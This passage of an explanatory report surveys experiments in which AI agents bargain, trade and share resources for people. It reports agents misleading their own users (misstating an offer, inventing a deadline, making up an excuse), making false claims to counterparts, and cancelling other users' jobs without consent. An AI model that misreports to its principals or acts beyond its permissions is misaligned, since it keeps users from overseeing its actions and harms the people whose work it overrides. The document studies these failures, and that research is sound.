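| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so these are large differences. They add up to about $13 for somebody who makes five deals.

The price estimates compare sales of the same item across the four markets. They could still be too high, because an item has a price only if it sells, and Opus agents may have picked better opportunities. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

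Suppose two Haiku agents would trade an item for $12. If the two price effects simply add, the price would be:

- $14.68 if only the seller switched to Opus;
- $9.55 if only the buyer did;
- $12.23 if both did.

When both people upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the effects on price almost cancel. If Opus cost each person an extra $1 per deal, both would still want it, because it would move the price by more than $2 in their favour whatever the other person used. But once both had it, the seller would be 77 cents worse off than when both used Haiku, and the buyer $1.23 worse off. On price alone, this is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the upgrade in the first-price auction, which left one advertiser better off.

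That conclusion could change if better agents found trades that would otherwise not have happened. Opus users completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets, but they may have taken those deals from Haiku users. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the real market, where everyone had Opus, and the other three markets averaged 199. These totals give no sign that stronger agents increase the amount of trade.

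Haiku's users have a reason to reject their outcomes, because a more capable agent would have got them a better price. But nothing suggests that Haiku disobeyed them. It appears to have bargained less well, and the money its users lost on price went to the people they traded with.

### Why people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was about a fifth of a point higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

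The average fairness score would hide some complaints because the scale has unfairness at both ends. A deal that greatly favours the buyer and one that greatly favours the seller average out to 4. Still, if people had clearly seen that Haiku was costing them money, their satisfaction scores should have been lower.

People also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people whose agents get them worse deals may not realize it.

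That seems likely, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 61% of all users preferred the Opus result, as in this sample, a test this small would detect that preference less than a fifth of the time. The 11 also weren't necessarily mistaken. Their agents bought and sold different things in each market, and somebody who got a book they had wanted for years might reasonably not care about having overpaid by $3.

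A worse deal would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because an ordinary user sees only one result, while these participants could compare four. The person whose bike sold for $38 would have to know that another agent could have got $65 for it. The florist with cruder bidding software has the same difficulty, because its bill doesn't show what it would have paid with better software.

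All 69 participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they were given the money they spent. Only 52 of them finished the survey. The participants were also trading with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. A professional reseller with a better agent might press its advantage much harder.

### Aggressive instructions and higher asking prices

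Some participants wanted their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Any increase in those participants' chance of selling an item was not statistically significant, and they paid no less as buyers.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

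The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to write as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character in listings for a plush dog and a spray-painted pumpkin. But a fierce manner, like the cowboy persona, may change what an agent writes without changing the prices it accepts.

The asking price is a different kind of instruction, closer to the values that users report to their agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's meta-game. Sellers who stated higher prices received more, but they may have owned better things. Anthropic did not assign asking prices or bargaining styles at random, so Project Deal cannot show how much a seller would gain by exaggerating.

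### What the agents did not know

One participant found out at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had learned from a short interview what he liked, but apparently not what he already had, and it couldn't go back and ask him.

The buyer has good reason to reject the purchase, because an instruction such as "I already have a snowboard" would have prevented it. Poor bargaining wasn't the problem, since a faithful agent working from the same interview could have bought the same board at an excellent price. A better interviewer might have asked what he owned, but people who write instructions rarely list everything they don't need.

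Anthropic looked at this problem more closely in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and a Claude agent then traded on their behalf to get them a book they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

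An agent's ranking of the ten books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but on the other 39% of pairs, the agent would choose the book its owner liked less.

The agents traded well given what they knew, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Suppose Ana has a thriller and Ben has a history book, and each would rather have the other's book. If Ana's agent has wrongly concluded that she loves thrillers, it will turn down the swap. Both people would have preferred to trade, even though neither agent ignored its instructions or bargained badly.

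Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. A stronger model does not solve the information problem, though, because it may bargain more effectively for the wrong book.

### Losses that even perfect bargainers would have

Agents can also waste value even when each understands its own principal perfectly, because neither knows the other side's position. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle. The buyer is equally likely to value it at $100 or $60, and only the buyer knows which. The seller's agent can make only one offer.

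- If it asks for $60, it always sells and gains $20.
- If it asks for $100, it sells half the time and gains $60 when it does, an average of $30.

An agent faithful to the seller asks $100 for the bicycle. Half the time, it loses a sale that would have been worth $20 to the buyer and seller together. A buyer who values the bicycle at $60 could say so, but a buyer who values it at $100 would have good reason to make the same claim.

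To judge AI negotiators fairly, then, we need to know how much value ideal bargainers would have lost in the same position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) makes this comparison for a supply contract. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The setting is close to a real use, because Walmart already has AI agents negotiating small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

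Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment until one accepts. The buyer knows more about customer demand than the seller does. Each agent's instructions include the profit formulas, the probabilities of different levels of demand, and the cost of delay.

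Liang and Xu's benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's moves. Even ideal bargainers take 1.25 rounds on average in this game, because the other side sometimes rejects the first offer. Liang and Xu then classify the agents' actions by whether they create value, transfer it to the other side, or destroy it.

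### Value created and destroyed

The AI agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations. Before counting any cost of delay, they captured 95.4% of the total profit that fully informed parties could have made. The strongest models captured 98.9% and the weakest 91.0%.

The agents were slow, however, taking 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu calculate that the delay cost between 21% and 34% of the best possible profit, depending on the assumed cost of waiting. If each extra round reduces a deal's value by 10%, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Both firms, as principals, would prefer the same contract sooner. But ideal bargainers would also lose some profit to delay, so only the loss beyond that counts as a shortcoming of the agents.

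That large figure depends on a high delay cost. Two AI agents can exchange three offers very quickly, so a firm ordering next month's packaging might lose almost nothing by waiting. Liang and Xu describe the delay cost as a stress test, not an estimate of how much firms mind waiting. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 versus 2.75) and apparently used them to find better contracts.

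The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The losing firm would have done better with no deal, and its agent had the formula needed to see this, so a faithful and competent agent would have refused. The other firm may have gained, so such a contract doesn't always reduce the firms' combined profit, but the principal who lost money still has reason to reject it.

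Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar mistakes in simulated sales where AI agents represented both consumers and merchants. They warned that odd behaviour by the agents could cost users money, for example through overspending. A buyer whose agent goes over budget can complain that it exceeded its limits, but the florist can't make that complaint because the florist's software stayed within them.

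### Who gets the profit

Project Deal might suggest that the more capable model always gets the better price, but it compared only two models from one company. Liang and Xu found that the provider predicted who gained more reliably than capability did. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the profit was:

- 40% for OpenAI's models;
- 50% for Google's Gemini models;
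- 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Within one provider's range, the stronger model did better. Against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer got 37.9% of the profit with GPT-5.2 and 35.2% with the weaker GPT-5-mini. Between providers, this pattern did not hold. Alibaba's strongest model was highly capable, but as a seller against other companies' models it got only 27% of the profit. Gemini got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

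A firm that chose its selling agent from a general ranking of AI models could therefore do badly even if the agent made no obvious mistake. The agent could quickly reach an efficient contract that earned both sides a profit, while a different agent would have won the firm a much larger share. The firm's share depends on how well its agent bargains as a seller against that particular opponent.

Part of the difference comes from conversation. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The profit formulas had not changed, so the language must have affected how the agents divided the money.

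### Telling an agent to be patient

In their experiment, Liang and Xu told each agent how much its side minded delay, expressed as a number, and both agents knew both numbers. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents split the profit.

A simpler theory shows why. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two fully informed parties take turns making offers. Let δ1 be the fraction of a deal's value that remains for the first party after waiting one round, and δ2 the same for the second. The party that makes the first offer gets

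(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2)

of the total. Suppose that both principals really lose 10% per round, but can tell their agents that they lose only 5%.

| Loss per round told to the first agent | Told to the second agent | First party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 69.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 34.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 51.3% |

Each principal gains by exaggerating its patience, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, the split is almost the same as if neither had. In Rubinstein's model this causes no overall loss, because the parties agree in the first round. Real AI agents take about three rounds, so an agent given an exaggerated level of patience may hold out while the delay hurts its principal. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the AI model and on whether it was buying or selling.

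A principal whose agent got a poor share may therefore have been able to do better with different instructions, though Project Deal's results on aggression might suggest otherwise. The two experiments are consistent if the effect depends on what the instruction says. A request to haggle hard mostly affects the agent's manner, while a figure for the principal's patience changes what the agent should accept. In Liang and Xu's game, the opposing agent also knew this figure and could concede more because of it. In an ordinary market, an agent would have to convince the other side that its principal was in no hurry.

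Two other studies that Liang and Xu discuss also found a larger effect from the people writing the instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) held the model constant and found that results still varied with who had instructed it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition with 286 participants and more than 180,000 negotiations, in which the strategy written into the instructions was a central influence. Competitors who carefully design a strategy probably differ from one another more than office workers in a ten-minute interview do, which would help explain why instructions mattered more in the competition.

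### Keeping the user in the conversation

In Project Deal, the agents could not consult anyone after the interview. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when the user stays involved. They ran every combination of seven bargaining games and eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs.

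Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. It talked to the agent before the negotiation, answered questions during it and had to approve the final deal. The agent on the other side ran on the same model but had no user. In further tests, the user either took part only at the start or sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout compared with no user |
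|---|---|
| Involved throughout | +13.7% |
| Involved only at the start | +7.0% |
| Neutral messages only | −0.3% |

Missing information does not easily explain the gain, because agents working alone had their principals' private preferences and limits in their instructions, while agents working with a user had to ask for them. The agents working alone still settled for less than they could have got with some encouragement, so they were not fully faithful by the strict definition.

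Some of the gain may have come from a second AI model helping with the negotiation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, 19.0%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% with a copy of itself as the user, so help from a stronger model can't fully explain the gains.

The average also combines very different games. Payouts rose by 35.8% when the parties bargained over the price of a single item and by 25.9% when they divided $100. In these games, once there is a deal, one side's gain is the other's loss. If a user who would have received $50 of the $100 got 25.9% more, the other side would get about $37.

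There was no significant gain in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. In one, two campers divide food, water and firewood. If one mostly wants water and the other mostly wants firewood, both do well by giving up what they need less. A firmer opening offer does little to help them find such a trade. On average, agents with users opened more aggressively, and opening offers were closely related to payouts.

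The user's involvement seems to have shifted value from one side to the other more than it created new value. In these comparisons, Pan and colleagues gave only one side a user at a time. If both sides had users pressing for more, much of the advantage might disappear, as it does in Project Deal when Opus represents both people.

### False reports and human approval

Pan and colleagues also had another AI model check the conversations for false claims, invented urgency and promises outside the scope of the deal. Such behaviour towards the other side roughly doubled when a user was present. One agent, for instance, threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none.

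In 14.3% of games, an agent misbehaved towards its own user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another told its user it would close the deal within two minutes unless they objected, although the game had no time limit.

These are agent errors, because no principal asked for the misbehaviour and it was unrelated to payouts. It also continued when the user sent only neutral messages. In a harmless case from Project Deal, with no user present, an agent arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog blamed its slow reply on a house move it had made up.

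Requiring a person to approve each deal doesn't necessarily protect against this. Pan and colleagues' users had to approve deals, but they could see only what their own agent told them, not the messages between the agents. A user who is told that the offer is $52 has no reason to object. Payouts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the agents that misled their users did not earn systematically less.

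People may also defer to an agent when they are able to judge for themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. The agent favoured an option that Anthropic had chosen at random, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. They were not bargaining, and people may resist more when their own money is at stake. But these analysts were experts working in their own field, and most people selling an old bicycle know much less about its value than the analysts knew about statistics.

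## One agent per user compared with one agent for everyone

People who share a budget or a calendar can each send an agent to look after their own interests, or they can let a single agent serve them all. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five AI models. In all four settings they tried, the group generally did worse with separate agents, although better instructions sometimes reversed the result. The settings were:

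- researchers sharing an overnight computing budget;
- programmers competing for testing time before a software release;
- patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups of people ordering food or booking a trip together.

In each setting, there is too little of something to give all users what they asked for. The single agent, or *coordinator*, receives every user's request, while each agent in a team starts with only its own user's. Only some teams can exchange messages. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that current models can handle alone, so that gaps in performance would mostly reflect coordination.

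### A shared computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Their jobs need almost three times as much.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 product tests | 72 million | Executives will review the results on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
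| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need to |
| Rosa | A two-stage build | 90 million | Friday is fine |

All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget in about five hours, but each needs 15 hours to finish, so the researchers get no results. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which together need 99 million tokens.

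The study scored each group by the value of its finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible plan. These are the averages over 25 such scenarios, with four, eight or sixteen users:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, most agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, or about 2.6 active agents in a small team and 1.6 in a large one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also started later and used more tokens on jobs that never finished. These wasted tokens were the factor most closely associated with their lower scores.

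Other agents overstepped by interfering with jobs that weren't theirs. The lab's software let any agent stop any job, and GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank jobs without the owner's consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in the runs where this happened, probably because it freed up some of the budget. But if Nadia's agent cancels Viktor's experiments, Viktor has good reason to object even if the group's score goes up. These counts depend on another Claude model's judgments of whether the owner had agreed, which the researchers did not check against people's.

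### Releases, appointments and group orders

The gap was smaller in the software release, where four programmers each wanted a change included before a deadline. Teams with messages delivered 81% of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator delivered 92% and 93%. In the hardest scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on the only testing machine, but only 105 minutes remained. One change closed a security hole, and another could wait until later in the month. The coordinator almost always put the more valuable change first. Teams did so for only 19% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than a random order.

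At the clinic, an agent can book an urgent patient only by moving somebody's routine appointment. It succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone a routine test. His daughter, calling about her inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. Under the clinic's rules, he needs the test that day. A coordinator hears both calls, but in a team with one agent per user, each agent hears only one.

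The researchers ran each scenario with the facts scattered like this and again with each patient giving all the facts in one call.

| Success rate | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | One call: coordinator | One call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
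| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap disappears when one agent has all the facts. Opus 5 teams do about equally badly either way, so scattered information can't be their main problem.

These teams could exchange messages, but most models did as well or better without them. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them, and Qwen teams 80.9% and 76.5%. Teams without messages could still leave notes on a patient's record, which may have been all the communication they needed. The computing budget had no such shared record, and teams without messages achieved almost nothing on it.

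The clinic comparison somewhat favours the coordinator because it includes only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This excludes any scenarios where a coordinator would struggle and a team would do better.

In the group orders, the score depended on one user's particular request. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, wanted two inexpensive gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues could have full meals within a $92 limit. Following his request brings the order to $91.90. Across all 25 scenarios, the coordinator honoured the user's request 88% of the time with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other did so 44% of the time with Opus 5 and 37% with Sonnet 5.

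In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, somebody had sent the request to the agent before it placed the order or booking, but the agent had the request in view when it acted only 47% to 67% of the time. In most runs, an agent also changed part of the order or booking in a way that contradicted the request. The score leaves out how well the other users did, so it may overstate how badly the teams served the group.

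### What helped the teams

On the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Scores rose by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on team size. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But the researchers also told every lead to put the tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while their request to the coordinator ended "Do your best for everyone." The lead's better instructions may explain its advantage.

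A lead without such guidance lowered the team's score in the hardest software release, from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. When the lead and the agents all knew the release manager's priorities, and the lead dropped the least important change at the start, the scores rose to 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities reached 97% without any lead. Each of these successful variants had only about five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

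At the clinic, three additions to the agents' instructions worked best:

- don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit;
- act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller;
- book the appointment before ending the call.

Across all the clinic scenarios, the new instructions raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but they didn't have the new instructions, so we don't know whether a team would still beat a coordinator that did.

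A small change to the ordering platform fixed many failed group orders. The researchers reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% without the check. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

### Fifty agents on the same road

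Agents that run on the same model can also fail together without communicating, if they react alike to the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

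When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would probably see it and crowd the road it named, raised the average to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the busy road to avoid a rush onto the other one that never happened, and they were still doing so after 100 rounds.

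When 47 agents use one road and three use the other, a trip on the busy road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need only 26.4, so this split is not an equilibrium. An even split is an equilibrium, because switching alone would lengthen an agent's trip from 60 to 61.6 minutes. Agents that chose by coin flip every morning would average only 60.8 minutes, so nearly all the lost time comes from poor choices rather than conflicting interests.

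People did much better. In twelve groups of 20, trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether the group saw the tip and warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some participants consistently followed the less crowded road and others consistently avoided it, which probably helped keep traffic balanced between the roads.

Another 240 people shared the roads with AI agents. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have been better off choosing their own roads.

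The warning's effect depends on the model. It added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Warning only some of the agents led to shorter trips than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, trips averaged 95 minutes when all of them received the tip and warning, 71 when all saw only the previous day's times, and 65 when five received the warning and the other 15 saw the times.

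### Servers left idle

The same team found a similar pattern when the shared information was correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and chose between two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine jobs remained for the last round, and server A could take six of them and server B two.

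The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to server A. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly all of them chose A, so server B sat idle and only about six jobs finished. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents instead sent most requests to the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

Everyone choosing A is not an equilibrium either. Each agent then has a six-in-nine chance of success, while one that moved to B would be certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues calculated what better choices would achieve:

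| How the nine agents choose | Average jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Seven go to A and two to B | 8 |
| Each picks A with the probability that is best for the group, 74% | 7.40 |
| Each picks A with the equilibrium probability, 81% | 7.29 |
| Four of the five models in the experiment | About 6 |

Of the two jobs lost, about 0.60 comes from agents choosing independently and 0.11 from each looking after its own job. The remaining 1.29 comes from choosing worse than the equilibrium. The seven-two split is also an equilibrium, so self-interested agents need not lose anything if they can agree on who goes where. The agents in this test did not know that nine jobs remained, but telling Luna and Haiku this in a separate test didn't reduce the crowding overall.

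What helped was giving the agents different information. The researchers added a random number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for.

| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Otherwise identical agents could use their different numbers to make different choices. Haiku kept choosing A regardless of its number, and Luna's choices barely changed. Crowding also does no harm when there is enough time or capacity. With only six jobs left, or one more round to go, every job that could be finished was, even though almost every agent chose A first.

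### Are these equilibrium losses?

In the two-slot ad auction, value was lost even though neither bidding agent could do better by changing its own bids, so more capable agents would not necessarily have helped. *Worse Together* does not calculate an equilibrium for its settings, but much of the gap it reports seems to have a different cause, since agents often had a better move available and did not make it.

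Nadia's agent had better options than letting every job run out of tokens. The software let it cancel other users' jobs, though it may not have needed to, since Omar and Rosa had told their agents to give way. Once those two agents had dropped their jobs, Nadia's agent could have cut 15 of its 40 tests, and the rest would have fitted within the computing budget alongside Viktor's experiments. Without that cut, none of its tests would finish. Following the users' instructions would have avoided most of the loss.

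At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often failed to act on what they knew. In 57% of the cases where they missed an urgent patient when the facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action. Booking the appointment would have served that agent's own patient, and the three extra instructions helped a lot. Both suggest that the agents lacked good procedures more than they faced a real conflict.

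*CooperBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses in coding agents that work together. The agents left out key information, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. Being able to communicate did not by itself improve their coordination.

The software release comes closer to a true conflict. If the agent with the least important change took the testing machine first, the security fix could miss the deadline. The security fix's agent could cancel the other test, but its notes included an instruction to leave other users' tests alone unless those users agreed. Giving way would only hurt the user with the less important change. However, all the agents also had instructions in their notes to let the least important change slip, and Opus 5 agents mostly did so once they knew which change it was.

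Conflicts over a shared resource can produce equilibrium losses. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *competitive resource overreach*, in which each agent's demand makes sense for its own task but the combined demand exceeds what the system can supply. If Omar had wanted all his checks finished, his agent might have rushed to spend the tokens before Nadia's could. Neither agent would then gain by holding back.

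*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) proves that when N agents search for something, the price of anarchy can reach 2 − 1/N. Suppose four agents each open one box, and those that find a prize split it. One box has a 50% chance of holding the prize, and four others have a 12.5% chance each. If all four agents open the likeliest box, each gets an eighth of the prize on average, and an agent that switched alone to another box would average the same. The group then finds the prize 50% of the time, but it would find it 87.5% of the time if the agents opened the likeliest box and three others. Better reasoning by each agent on its own behalf would not be enough to fix this.

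### An experiment to separate the causes

To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers could change the agents' goals and their skill separately:

1. Run a team as in *Worse Together*, with each agent serving its own user.
2. Run the same agents with the same tools and information, but tell all of them to maximize the group's total value. Conflicting goals can't explain any loss that remains.
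3. Return to the original goals and replace one agent with a program that calculates the best moves for its user, given how the others behave. If that user does better, the original outcome was not an equilibrium.
4. Replace every agent with such a program and let the programs adjust until none can gain by changing its own behaviour. Any loss that remains is an equilibrium loss.

The computing budget would be a good place to try this, because the researchers assigned a value to every job and could calculate the best plan exactly. Each comparison would need many runs, since results vary so much by chance. Almost half of the failed Opus 5 group orders succeeded when the researchers ran them again.

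The second step would still not show whether an agent failed because it couldn't do the task or because it didn't pursue the goal it was given. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found a way to tell these causes apart. They told ten agents to maximize the group's revenue by exchanging pieces of information, which cost nothing to send, and then automated either the requests or the replies.

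When replies were automatic, teams running on OpenAI's o3 achieved 95% of the best possible result, so the model could do the work. When requests were automatic and the agents only had to answer them, the teams achieved 15%. The agents were withholding information even though they gained nothing by it. Newer models may behave differently from these 2025 ones, but the same method would work on them. It also helps in choosing a remedy, because a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions helped those that struggled with the task.

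## What carries over from ad auctions to negotiation, and what does not

The table compares the main cases so far. A principal has reason to reject an outcome if other instructions would have worked better, if everyone involved would prefer another outcome, or if a more capable agent would have got a better deal.

| Case | Faithful agents? | Who lost | Reason to reject | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
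| Google's August 2026 change | Only if the target was an aim, not a ceiling | Advertisers with tight budgets | Other instructions | Google changed how its software applied the target |
| Two ad slots, second-price | Yes | Both advertisers | Everyone prefers another outcome | One agent spent its slack on its rival's best slot |
| Two ad slots, first-price | Yes | Mostly the seller | Everyone prefers another outcome | More flexible bidding software |
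| Two firms reporting false costs | Yes, to false instructions | Both firms | Both firms prefer honest reports | Each firm gained by misreporting |
| Project Deal | Apparently | People with the weaker agent | More capable agent | Weaker bargaining |
| The second snowboard | Apparently | The buyer | Other instructions | The agent didn't know he had one |
| Loss-making supply contracts | No | The firm that lost money | More capable agent | The agent accepted a bad deal |
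| Shared computing budget | Often not | Most of the group | More capable agent | Agents failed to act |

Theorists assumed in the auction models that agents were faithful to their principals, but many agents in the experiments with AI models were not. Bad results in the two settings may therefore have different causes.

### The argument from auctions

The argument for applying the auction results to negotiation has three premises and a conclusion:

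1. Each agent does what its principal asked.
2. What a principal gets depends on all the agents together.
3. Some stable joint results are bad for the principals.
4. Therefore, checking each agent alone cannot guarantee a good outcome.

The experiments give the least support to the premise that agents are faithful. If an agent signs a contract that loses its firm money, testing that agent alone could reveal the fault, so the case does not support the argument. But this kind of failure seems to be getting rarer. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models sometimes accepted loss-making contracts, while the strongest never did. As agents improve, a larger share of the remaining losses should be the kind that auction theory describes.

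The clearest evidence that results depend on the whole group comes from the two-server experiment, in which Ezaki and colleagues added random numbers to the agents' instructions. They used 24 numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Both versions used the same full set of instructions, grouped differently.

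Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol sent 160 of their 216 requests to the larger server in the first version and 158 in the second, so testing them one at a time would have shown almost no difference. Yet none of the 24 groups finished all eight possible jobs when the numbers matched, while nine did when the numbers differed.

The two-slot auction shows that stable results can be bad for the principals. Such results are not inevitable, since the same auction has another equilibrium that wastes nothing. Faithful negotiators can also lose value, as the bicycle seller's agent did when it asked for $100, the best price given what it knew.

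In a second-price auction without budgets, an inspector could guarantee half of the achievable value by checking separately that each agent keeps within its limit and never bids below its advertiser's value. Individual checks can support a guarantee when the inspector knows how the agents' actions combine, which the auction rule specifies, but two agents negotiating in ordinary language have no comparable rule.

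### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a general way to separate these failures. A delegation game has one agent for each principal, and only the agents act. Each outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents pursue and one for what the principals want.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The first number in each pair belongs to the first car or its passenger.

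| Routes | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes the motorway, second the beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes the beach road, second the motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5, when they could have had 10. Better cooperation between the cars might not fix this, because the cars' own total is 8 whichever of them takes the beach road, but the passengers' total is 10 in one case and 6 in the other.

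The framework scores a game on four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent does for itself, given what the others do, on a scale from its worst available result to its best.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match one another's.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best joint result.

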